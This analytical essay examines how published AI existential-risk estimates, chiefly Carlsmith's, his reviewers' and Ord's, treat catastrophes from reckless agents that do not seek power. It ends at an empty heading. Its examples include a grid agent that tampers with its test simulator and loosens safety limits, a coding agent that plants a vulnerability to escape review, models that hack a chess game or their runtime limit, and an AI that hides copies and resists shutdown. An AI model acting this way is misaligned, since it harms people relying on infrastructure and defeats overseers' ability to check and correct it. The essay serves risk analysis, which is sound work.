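# How published estimates of AI existential risk treat catastrophes that involve no power-seeking

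## What is a non-power-seeking AI catastrophe, and how can an estimate treat it?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and survey respondents have estimated its probability, but their estimates differ in what they count. Most of the discussion concerns takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity by seeking power. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page last revised in 2024, describes a future controlled by malign AI agents as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario.

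An AI system can also do enormous harm without seeking power. An agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line) might wreck a power grid because that happened to be the shortest way to a good score. Whether a published probability of AI catastrophe covers such a disaster depends on how its author defines the key terms, and authors define them quite differently.

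### Misalignment, power-seeking and recklessness

A system is misaligned when goals or dispositions it acquired, usually in training, lead it to behave in ways its designers or users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives two small examples. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, chopped as fast as it could, and went on to deforest new environments. The paper argues that some misalignment of this sort is unsurprising, but an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs misalignment in a much stronger sense.

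An AI system seeks power when it acts to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom from correction that nobody meant it to have. A non-power-seeking catastrophe involves no such behavior. The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means help with almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its intermediate ones, because resources, information and better cognition are useful for so many purposes. The paper groups most of these intermediate goals under power-seeking.

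The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose risk estimate rests on premises about power-seeking, lists conditions an AI system must meet before it would seek power in the way takeover stories assume. It must make plans, including some that involve "going rogue". It must care about consequences far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. Going rogue must also seem better to it overall than its best alternative, given the chance of failure and any reluctance about the steps involved. Carlsmith describes systems that lack the planning or the long-range concern as not dangerous "in this way", which leaves open the possibility that they are dangerous in other ways.

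A reckless agent is a misaligned agent that does not seek power but pursues a task or a flawed goal while disregarding harm or constraints. The AI developer Anthropic, writing about incidents with its own models, describes recklessness in nearly the same way, as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". A catastrophe that a reckless agent causes is a non-power-seeking catastrophe, or "accident" for short.

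### Four ways to lose a power grid

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for managing an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and the number of outages drops. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The agent's score is excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

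The agent in this story is competent. An agent that took random actions could hardly get a code change accepted, let alone bring down a grid, which is why Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to competence.

In a takeover that used the same grid, by contrast, the agent might well keep the power on. It would hide copies of itself, collect passwords and use its control of the electricity supply to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would need to stay in charge to carry out its plans.

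Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, attackers would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. A reckless agent would presumably have to cause a blackout of about the same size to do the same damage, though it would already have access to the control software.

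The remaining category is malfunction, where nothing is wrong with the system's goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, also gives a power grid example here, in which an agent overloads a transmission line and burns it out without knowing that the line needs maintenance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures "pure malfunction" and gives the example of a rare string of characters that made some early language models explain an entirely unrelated word.

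Shah and colleagues separate malfunction, which they call "mistakes", from misalignment by asking whether the system knew it was causing harm the developer did not intend. They use "know" broadly, to cover any information in the model or its training process that could in principle predict the harm, even if the model could never put that information into words. A grid agent therefore counts as misaligned if its own model of the grid represents what the thresholds are for. So would the model that Anthropic reports was aware it was transgressing while it acted destructively for a user. Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. This judgement covers only agents that lack information. It is not a low estimate of accidents in general, because reckless agents may have all the information they need.

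*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts the cases more exactly by scoring six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions. The two most relevant here are intent, which is whether the harm is deliberate, and competency, which is whether the harm arises because a model succeeds at something people do not want or because it fails at something they do want. Chin rates AI-assisted cyberattacks as intentional and competent, and sudden loss of control, which Chin equates with takeover, as competent with "variable" intent. For sudden loss of control, the AI system need only be able to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

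Chin's six risks include neither a reckless agent nor a plain malfunction, but the two scales, competence and intent, can be extended to both. A reckless agent differs from a malfunction in competence and from misuse in intent. The scales don't reliably distinguish it from a takeover, because "variable" intent covers harm that nobody meant, so a column for power is needed to separate the two.

| | Is the harm deliberate? | Competence or failure? | Does the AI system seek power? | On the grid |
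|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent | No | Competence | No | Loosens safety thresholds to cut the outage count |
| Takeover | Varies | Competence | Yes | Uses the electricity supply to prevent its own shutdown |
| Misuse | Yes, by people | Competence | Not needed | Helps attackers cause a blackout |
| Plain malfunction | No | Failure | No | Overloads a line that it did not know needed repair |

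### Where the lines blur

The power column is harder to fill in than the table suggests. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to finish a job. Gaining access that nobody meant it to have is, on a literal reading, power-seeking. Carlsmith's discussion of time horizons helps somewhat. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computing power, but it may not have time to get it and use it. If the same agent had a month, the theft could be worthwhile, even though its disposition may be identical.

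A workable rule is to ask what the agent wants the access for and what causes the harm. The result is an accident if the agent uses the password once and the action itself does the damage. It belongs with takeover if the agent keeps the password so that people cannot correct it later, and that causes the damage. Even the grid agent's case is not entirely clear under this rule, because the agent tampered with the simulator, which was one of the utility's means of catching dangerous code. A strict reader could call that an attempt to escape correction, although the agent wanted only to pass the test.

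Flawed goals can also lead to either kind of disaster. Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes code and is rewarded according to how many of its proposed changes are deployed. The developers want it to write good code, but it learns the goal of getting changes deployed. At first it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice, and subtle faults get through, which is ordinary recklessness. Then the developers, pleased with its record, give it more permissions and less oversight. Still pursuing the same goal, it can now evade oversight by inserting a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without review.

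Marklund and colleagues prove a general result that cuts across the same line. They write *r\** for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and *r̂* for the proxy that the agent actually optimises. An untrained system delivers a value that is useless but harmless. A highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary objective delivers something far worse. Performance is "catastrophic" if it falls below a threshold between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true preferences, in bits:

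I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any single outcome, and *D* grows as the value of optimising an arbitrary objective falls towards zero. In a complicated world *p* is tiny, so the number of bits becomes impractically large. The theorem assumes that the desirability of one outcome reveals nothing about the desirability of another. This is a strong assumption, and a second version relaxes it only partly. The result does not depend on power, so it applies equally whether an agent falls below the threshold by loosening safety limits or by seizing the utility company.

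Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent would gather power or take a more direct route to its goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the argument that specialised behaviour tends to work better than general-purpose means such as gathering power, so a capable system may find a more direct route. The paper does not fully accept this argument, because for many open-ended goals a great deal of power would still be more useful than a moderate amount. If capable systems usually take the direct route, misalignment should cause more accidents relative to takeovers. An author's view on this question can therefore shape an estimate before the author assigns any numbers.

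The word "accident" can also be confusing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and variance, which is error that changes from one attempt to the next. They found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, and they expect future failures to look more like "industrial accidents" than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from models such as Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are well behind today's best. An industrial accident in their sense is erratic, but the grid agent would loosen the thresholds every time, so its failure would count as bias, as would a takeover.

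*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws a different distinction, between "adversarial" loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and "accidental" loss of control, which has systemic causes such as overdependence on AI or many agents interacting faster than people can supervise. A single reckless AI agent does not clearly fit either category.

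### Severity and the accident share

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. A lesser catastrophe is very large harm from which recovery is possible. Authors define the lower threshold differently. Chin counts harm as catastrophic if it involves on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. Stix and colleagues use a dollar scale, on which the middle band, "bounded" loss of control, starts at about $1.4 billion in damage and extinction is at the top, at $550 trillion. GovAI's $100 billion blackout is about seventy times the floor of that band and several thousand times smaller than the figure for extinction.

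The choice of bar affects accidents more than takeovers. A takeover is existential by definition, even if nobody dies, because lasting control over humanity is permanent disempowerment. An accident is existential only if it kills everyone or causes a collapse from which people never recover. Once the blackout ends, the utility restores the thresholds and people rebuild, unless the damage is too great for anyone to do so.

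The accident share makes the comparison explicit. At a stated level of severity *s*:

accident share = P(accident at least as bad as *s*) ÷ [P(accident at least as bad as *s*) + P(takeover at least as bad as *s*)]

The fraction's numerator and denominator both exclude misuse, plain malfunction and systemic causes. In an invented example, a forecaster might give a 2% chance each to accidents and takeovers that kill at least a million people, which makes the accident share one half. The same forecaster might give 0.1% to an accident that causes extinction and 0.9% to a takeover that does, which makes the share one tenth. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases, so a share means very little without a stated severity. The fraction also assumes that each disaster fits only one category, which the blurred cases above make doubtful.

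### Four treatments and four tests

An estimate's premises can exclude accidents. A conditional estimate multiplies the probabilities of several premises that must all hold, so it leaves out any scenario that fails one of them. If one premise is that AI systems seek power, and the author gives it 40%, then the other 60% of possible futures add nothing to the total, even if AI accidents destroy power grids in many of them. The result may be a good estimate of takeover risk, but it is only a lower bound on all risk from misalignment.

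An outcome question asks how likely a result such as extinction is, but not how it would happen. An accident that kills everyone counts toward the answer, but readers can't tell how much of the general figure comes from such accidents. A respondent who has only pictured takeover may not have considered accidents.

Some sources count accidents separately, usually through a cause question about what scenario or mechanism would produce the outcome. Readers can get the accident share directly only from these sources, and only if the category labelled "accident" matches the definition above. The remaining sources give a number for "AI risk" or "doom" without specifying whether it includes accidents.

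Four tests help to classify a source. The first is whether its definition requires power-seeking. Even a definition that never mentions power can exclude accidents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If the utility's engineers switch off the grid agent one minute after the blackout begins, they have regained control easily, so the blackout falls outside this definition however many people it kills.

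Which accidents a source covers depends on its severity threshold. A threshold of extinction excludes most imaginable accidents, while one of a billion dollars in damage includes many that nobody would call existential.

Shah and colleagues say that their four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. That suits their purpose, which is to match risks with remedies. But anyone who assigned probabilities to such categories could count one disaster twice and miss another, and a share calculated from those probabilities would be unreliable.

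AI Impacts lists malign agents, bad human actors, AI labour that people use in error, and destructive competition, but has no residual category. A reckless agent would have to be counted under error, although that category is mainly about people mishandling dangerous new capabilities. Windows on Theory's blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a catch-all for a bad outcome with many contributing factors and no single cause, and its author guesses that a bad outcome from advanced AI would fall there. A reckless agent might well be one of those factors, but its contribution would not be counted separately.

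## Does Carlsmith's power-seeking estimate leave accidents out?

Yes, Carlsmith deliberately left them out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he multiplied his probabilities for six premises and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A note he added in May 2022 raises the figure to more than 10%. Both numbers cover only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power and humanity permanently loses it. When he announced the report in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he described it as a first attempt to quantify "the risk from this version of the threat".

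### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, which he names after their three properties. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or kept power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

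Each credence below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
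| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% for premise 1 on 2021 forecasts of AI progress. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and keeps his other probabilities, gets an overall estimate of about 8%. His doubts about premise 2 come mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without strategic planning. On premise 3, he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation, but that it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters.

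Premise 4 sets the damage threshold at $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He lists the Chernobyl nuclear accident at roughly $770 billion and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. The damage can be added up across many incidents, and GovAI's $100 billion blackout would have to happen ten times to reach the threshold.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact result. With optimistic and pessimistic inputs, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. If he had included a risk of half a percentage point from accidents, it would have been too small to notice within that range.

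### Where a reckless agent drops out

To make the case for counting an accident as strong as possible, suppose the reckless grid agent is an APS system that runs most of the world's electricity supply. It loosens the safety thresholds to improve its score, which causes a blackout and then a collapse from which people never recover.

Premises 1 and 2 hold, since they only say that such systems are feasible and that people have reasons to build them. Premise 3 may not, because the grid agent is what Carlsmith calls "practically PS-aligned", meaning that it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. If developers learn to remove power-seeking from their systems but not recklessness, premise 3 is false, and the calculation ends there with no catastrophe counted. That scenario is part of the 60% probability Carlsmith gives to premise 3 being false.

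If premise 3 is true because other systems are prone to seek power, premise 4 excludes the accident. The blackout does far more than a trillion dollars of damage, but none of it comes from power-seeking. Another system might satisfy premise 4, but the blackout still wouldn't count toward it. Premises 5 and 6 also exclude the blackout, because they concern the growth of "this power-seeking" and the disempowerment that results from it.

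Carlsmith's estimate can also exclude an accident as early as premise 1. A reckless agent without strategic awareness might cause a disaster when nobody can yet build an APS system, in which case premise 1 is false.

Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking is broad, so a few borderline accidents satisfy more of his premises. If a grid system hacked into extra computers to work out how to route electricity, he would count that as power-seeking. Suppose the system hacked in only for that calculation, and the break-in did a trillion dollars of damage. This would be an accident if judged by the purpose of the access, yet it would satisfy premise 4. It would fail premise 5 unless the hacking itself grew into permanent control over humanity.

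Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, in an appendix, also leaves accidents out. It has three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. It drops the trillion-dollar threshold, but the disempowerment must still come from systems that seek power. He also restates the argument in positive terms, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of scenario. That 95% includes existential catastrophes that AI causes without seeking power, such as a blackout that ends civilisation, so it is not the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from AI altogether.

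### What the extra "percentage point or two" covers

After multiplying the probabilities of his premises, Carlsmith says he would probably raise the result by "a percentage point or two" to account for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit them. The increase does not cover accidents that involve no power-seeking. His examples include a developer who builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and a system that seeks power without meeting the full APS definition.

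In a footnote to the same sentence, Carlsmith says he is leaving out scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking. He gives two kinds, those in which AI systems empower people in the wrong ways and those in which "forms of misalignment that don't involve power-seeking lead to existential catastrophe". Existential accidents are of the second kind, so his estimate leaves them out.

Carlsmith also calls his estimate a lower bound, but he means a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He adds a rough percentage point or two for the power-seeking risk that the estimate misses. He gives no number for the risk from misalignment without power-seeking, although he says near the start that he is considering only power-seeking and that there are many other ways to worry about AI.

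The later figure of more than 10% is also the probability of existential catastrophe "from power-seeking AI", according to the 2022 note, so Carlsmith did not reach it by adding accidents. He did not publish new credences for the six premises with it, so readers can't tell which of them he had come to think more likely.

### Are his reasons for leaving accidents out good ones?

In Carlsmith's own power grid example, an AI system is supposed to send electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. He calls this misaligned and possibly quite harmful, but he sees no threat to "the entire future". The system neither seeks power nor resists when people take away its control of the grid.

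Carlsmith argues more generally that a system that doesn't seek more power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. He contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with greater intelligence than theirs. In a footnote on terminology, he considers basing his definitions on "catastrophic" behaviour but finds the word too broad, partly because not all such behaviour "scales in the problematic way power-seeking does".

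The first of these limits gives less protection when people have already handed over more power. The two-town system has very little power. But Carlsmith expects that much more of the world's infrastructure, including factories, weapons systems and electrical grids, may be automated by the time anyone builds APS systems. He raises this as an opportunity for systems that seek power, and it would also increase the damage that a reckless system could do with the access its operators gave it.

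Some harms may not take much power. In a written exchange with the reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith says that a misaligned system would not need a large share of the world's computing power to pose a serious threat. Building a bioweapon, for instance, might require access to the right infrastructure but comparatively little computing.

The argument about correction is strongest when the harm stops with the agent. Switching off the two-town system restores the second town's electricity, but a pathogen that an agent has already let out of a laboratory keeps spreading after engineers switch the agent off. Carlsmith partly acknowledges this in another footnote, where he says that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, though they lack its agency and intelligence. A reckless agent that released a pathogen would not need to resist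 anyone. Such a release is probably the best candidate for an accident that ends in extinction. However, the pathogen would still have to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, without an intelligent opponent adjusting its plans to human defences, and Carlsmith's argument is persuasive on this point.

Carlsmith also expects few such accidents because of instrumental convergence. To remain merely reckless, a strategically aware agent with bad objectives would have to keep overlooking power-seeking, even though it understood that power would be useful. He thinks such selective planning is possible but calls it "a delicate dance". He allows that training might produce it, because developers penalise the power-seeking they can see, and systems might learn to avoid such plans while still misbehaving in other ways. He says this would be great news for existential safety. It would reduce the risk of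 takeover, but any remaining misalignment would then show up as accidents.

Carlsmith's reasons make a fair case that accidents are a small part of the risk of extinction. They give much less support to the same claim about lesser catastrophes. People may well notice and correct a fault, but only after it has done a trillion dollars of damage. Even for power-seeking, his estimate falls from 14% for failures that do more than a trillion dollars of damage to 5% for an existential catastrophe. He gives no such figures for accidents, so his credences alone aren't enough to calculate accidents' share of the risk.

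### The reviewers answered the same narrow question

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by twelve people. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says their probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The form they filled in asked about a narrower risk than AI catastrophe in general. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave his probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". A reviewer who expected reckless agents to kill everyone had no reason to include that in the answer.

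The table's middle column shows the product of each reviewer's credences for premises 1 to 4. The last column shows the reviewer's own overall estimate, which may differ from the product of all six credences.

| Reviewer | Power-seeking failures above $1 trillion | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | No separate figure | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 47% | 65% |
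| Eli Lifland | 39% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 25% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 14% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 14% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 9% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 4% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 2% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Incomplete | Under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.00002% |

Only Lifland also estimated the probability of existential catastrophe of any kind involving AI, which he put at roughly 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six-premise argument. The extra five to ten points cover misuse as well as accidents. They also include some power-seeking, because Lifland thought the premises missed cases such as the deployment of systems that don't look attractive to deploy. Accidents could therefore account for most of the difference or almost none of it.

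Kokotajlo's numbers also contain a gap, since his six credences multiply to about 44% and his overall estimate is 65%. One of his objections was that splitting an argument into many stages can push the total too low, so the gap more likely reflects his distrust of the method than a wider set of disasters counted in the overall estimate.

No reviewer's main objection was that the argument left out reckless agents, and those who objected to its scope did so for other reasons. The anonymous computer scientist thought the framing omitted correlations between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment. Lifland wanted Carlsmith to estimate the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely, and suspected that asking about each step towards disaster biased the answer downwards. Carlsmith replied that such an estimate would also include misuse, mediocre outcomes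 and even risks unrelated to AI.

Some of the reviewers' reasoning also bears on accidents. Ben Garfinkel, in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave premise 3 only 15%. He discusses an AI system that learned to look as though it was gripping an object, because the people rating it could not tell the difference. He argues that people would have to keep rewarding increasingly terrible behaviour over a long period for this kind of error to lead to competent world conquest. That is a good reason to doubt that simple training errors lead to takeover, but it gives little reason to doubt that they lead to accidents. An agent that runs a power grid and learns to lower its outage count without preventing outages is making the same kind of error with more at stake.

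Garfinkel also compares plane crashes, which happen unless engineers take great care, with exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce. He leaves open whether an AI system that kills everyone would be more like the plane or the trousers. For accidents short of extinction, the plane seems the better comparison, because an agent with a flawed score and access to real equipment can do harm without any unusual further failure.

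Accidents may have influenced the estimate through premise 4, which concerns power-seeking by APS systems that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. One reviewer was unsure what that much damage should look like, and his suggestions included a financial crash and a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. Several of the suggested disasters could easily be accidents, and a reviewer who pictured them might have let accidents influence the answer, even though the premise covers only power-seeking. Premise 5, which requires that the power-seeking disempower humanity, would still remove most of that influence from the final figure.

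Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing that accidents are unlikely. He expects developers to solve the more basic alignment problems, such as getting a system to do roughly what people want in the immediate future, because AI systems would be useless otherwise. Commercial pressure surely removes much of the recklessness, but Anthropic's account of destructive behaviour by its own models suggests that some remains, and a system that is useful nearly all the time can still be dangerous the rest of the time. Aschenbrenner is also much less optimistic about lesser disasters. He finds damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, and says that his arguments about correction don't necessarily make it less likely.

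A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, later reviewed the report using a very similar survey. 80,000 Hours reports that their median began at 0.3% by 2070 and that their aggregate forecast rose to 1% after they worked as a team and debated the arguments. Readers can learn no more about accidents from these low numbers than from the high ones.

### Does a catastrophe need an agent at all?

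Another objection to Carlsmith's argument is that an AI system could help to cause an existential catastrophe without planning anything. Advanced capability might be enough, because people can supply the planning and strategic awareness. In one version, a person secretly uses a powerful optimiser that cannot plan strategically to take over the world. In another, an intelligence agency directs an AI system to infiltrate foreign governments. The precedent is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It had no agency of its own and relied on years of human planning.

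These are all cases of misuse. Carlsmith's footnote explicitly leaves out AI systems that empower people in the wrong ways, so the objection identifies an additional risk without undermining any of his premises. One reply is that the person and the AI system together have all three APS properties, with the person supplying the agency that the system lacks. This difference matters in practice, though, because police and access controls can act on people, and one person can direct only so many systems at once. Another reply is that humanity might recover from even terrible misuse, but it could not recover if a single ruler gained permanent control over everyone else.

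The objection does little to bring accidents into the estimate, because it removes agentic planning from the argument and leaves power-seeking in. The grid agent does plan, and it may understand its strategic position perfectly well, but it doesn't try to gain power. To include accidents, a critic would have to keep agentic planning, take power-seeking out of premises 3 to 5, and then find a new explanation for how the damage becomes permanent.

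### The later essays and the 80,000 Hours profile

Carlsmith's 2025 essays keep the focus on power-seeking and, if anything, narrow it. Their conditions for "going rogue" include long-term objectives, which his 2021 definition of an APS system does not require. A reckless agent with a ten-minute task could be an APS system under the 2021 definition, but it would probably not meet the later conditions, however much harm it caused.

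80,000 Hours, which says Carlsmith's report informed much of its profile, makes a similar change. The dangerous systems it describes have long-term goals, good situational awareness and highly advanced capabilities. It argues that these systems may seek power and could succeed in disempowering humanity, and it refers readers elsewhere for other major risks from AI.

The profile's examples of present-day misbehaviour are more mixed. Some models hacked a chess game to give themselves a checkmate after researchers asked them to win. An AI system for scientific research tried to edit the code that limited its running time. The profile presents the second case as an attempt to gain resources, which fits Carlsmith's broad definition. But in both cases the AI was also just pursuing a task without regard for the rules, so the same evidence could support worrying about accidents.

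The profile also places estimates with different scopes side by side. Under a heading about the likelihood of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, it gives the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, followed by a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI at 5%. As the profile describes it, the survey question isn't limited to power-seeking, so an accident that caused human extinction would count. Carlsmith's original estimate was also 5%, but it excludes such accidents.

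## What do individual forecasters' overall figures cover?

Carlsmith used six premises to describe the event he was estimating. Most quoted AI risk figures come from a sentence in an interview or a post, and some come with hardly any description of the event. Such a figure is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but writers define doom differently. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as human extinction caused by AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website If Anyone Builds It, also includes "similarly disastrous outcomes". Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), calls doom a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe.

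An accident that kills everyone fits all three definitions, but the definitions bring other scenarios to mind. Axios reports that researchers fear that people will use AI to cripple critical infrastructure, and that autonomous systems will deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Neither scenario includes an agent that wrecks a power grid to improve its score.

### Ord's one in ten

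In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives "unaligned artificial intelligence" a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He counts extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out as existential catastrophes. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

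Ord explained his one-in-ten estimate in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity stays in charge of its future through that transition. The one in ten is the remaining 20% of that 50%. He said he was not claiming that AI would cause extinction, because even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. If the AI let people live, they would still have lost their potential.

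Read literally, this calculation includes some accidents. If an agent more intelligent than humanity killed everyone through carelessness, the disaster would count, because humanity would not have come through the transition in charge. The same disaster would not count if the agent were only good at managing power grids, because the first condition requires an agent more intelligent than humanity.

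However, Ord's reasons for the 20% figure are about takeover. In a book extract that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he relies on instrumental convergence to argue that sufficiently intelligent agents would try to overpower people. In his example, an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself online, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to work for it. Later in the book he says he focused on an AI system seizing control because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. The other threats he mentions there are a slow slide into a future that AI controls and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He doesn't mention an agent that causes a disaster without wanting control.

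The word "unaligned" doesn't settle the matter, because Ord never says exactly what he means by it. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists five things it might cover:

- systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want
- systems that are trying but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator
- systems that serve values humanity wrongly believes it holds
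- systems without agency that destabilise something important, such as nuclear strategy

A reckless agent belongs in the first group, although the example given there is an AI that schemes to seize power. Aird could not tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers all five, covers some and treats the rest as negligible, or covers some and leaves the rest without an estimate. The most natural reading is that Ord's definition might include accidents but that he added nothing to his estimate for them.

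### Could an accident fall under another of Ord's categories?

An AI accident might belong in several other rows of Ord's table of risks, because most of them describe a means of destruction rather than who or what sets it off. If a reckless agent released a pathogen from a laboratory, the result could count as an engineered pandemic, which Ord puts at one in 30. If it set off a nuclear war, the accident could fall under nuclear war, which he puts at one in 1,000. "Other anthropogenic risks", at one in 50, include dystopias, nanotechnology and "our most radical scientific experiments", and an experiment that an AI agent ran recklessly might barely qualify. Ord also gives one in 30 to unforeseen risks from human activity, but AI accidents hardly count as unforeseen because researchers already write about them.

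None of these rows appears to include much risk from accidents. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that most of the danger from engineered pandemics comes from people trying to cause widespread destruction. He said little comes from pathogens escaping from laboratories, since these are not very different from natural strains and would be unlikely to kill everyone. An AI agent could presumably design something much worse than today's laboratory strains, but an agent that was merely reckless would have to do so without intending mass death.

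He also counts a collapse only if it is global and leaves no civilisation, and he finds it very hard to see how even a nuclear war could do that. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing a regional collapse, and civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, which makes a permanent collapse even less likely. By this standard, the blackout caused by a reckless grid agent would have to be far worse than almost anything in history to be existential.

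### Has Ord changed his number?

In February 2024 Ord returned to his estimates in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new figures and said that "none of them have moved that far". He called the picture for AI mixed, because competition between the largest technology companies had made things worse while governments' new interest had made them better.

Ord also said that the takeover scenario he had focused on didn't directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents. He expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of them, though, and by September 2026 Axios was reporting great leaps in autonomy over the previous year. He also said that language models have read so much human writing that the difficulty is no longer about giving them enough information about ethics "but about making them care". That description fits a reckless agent, which knows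 what a safety threshold is for and loosens it anyway, but Ord did not draw that conclusion or estimate a separate risk from recklessness.

The summary of a more recent interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), gives 2038 as Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he describes as capable of taking over the world. It gives no new probability of catastrophe, but the date is hard to reconcile with the old calculation, because a median of 2038 implies much more than a 50% chance of such AI this century. If that chance were 80% and the chance of losing control were still one in five, the probability of catastrophe would be 16%. Either Ord's estimate has risen or he has become more optimistic about control.

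### Christiano's breakdown

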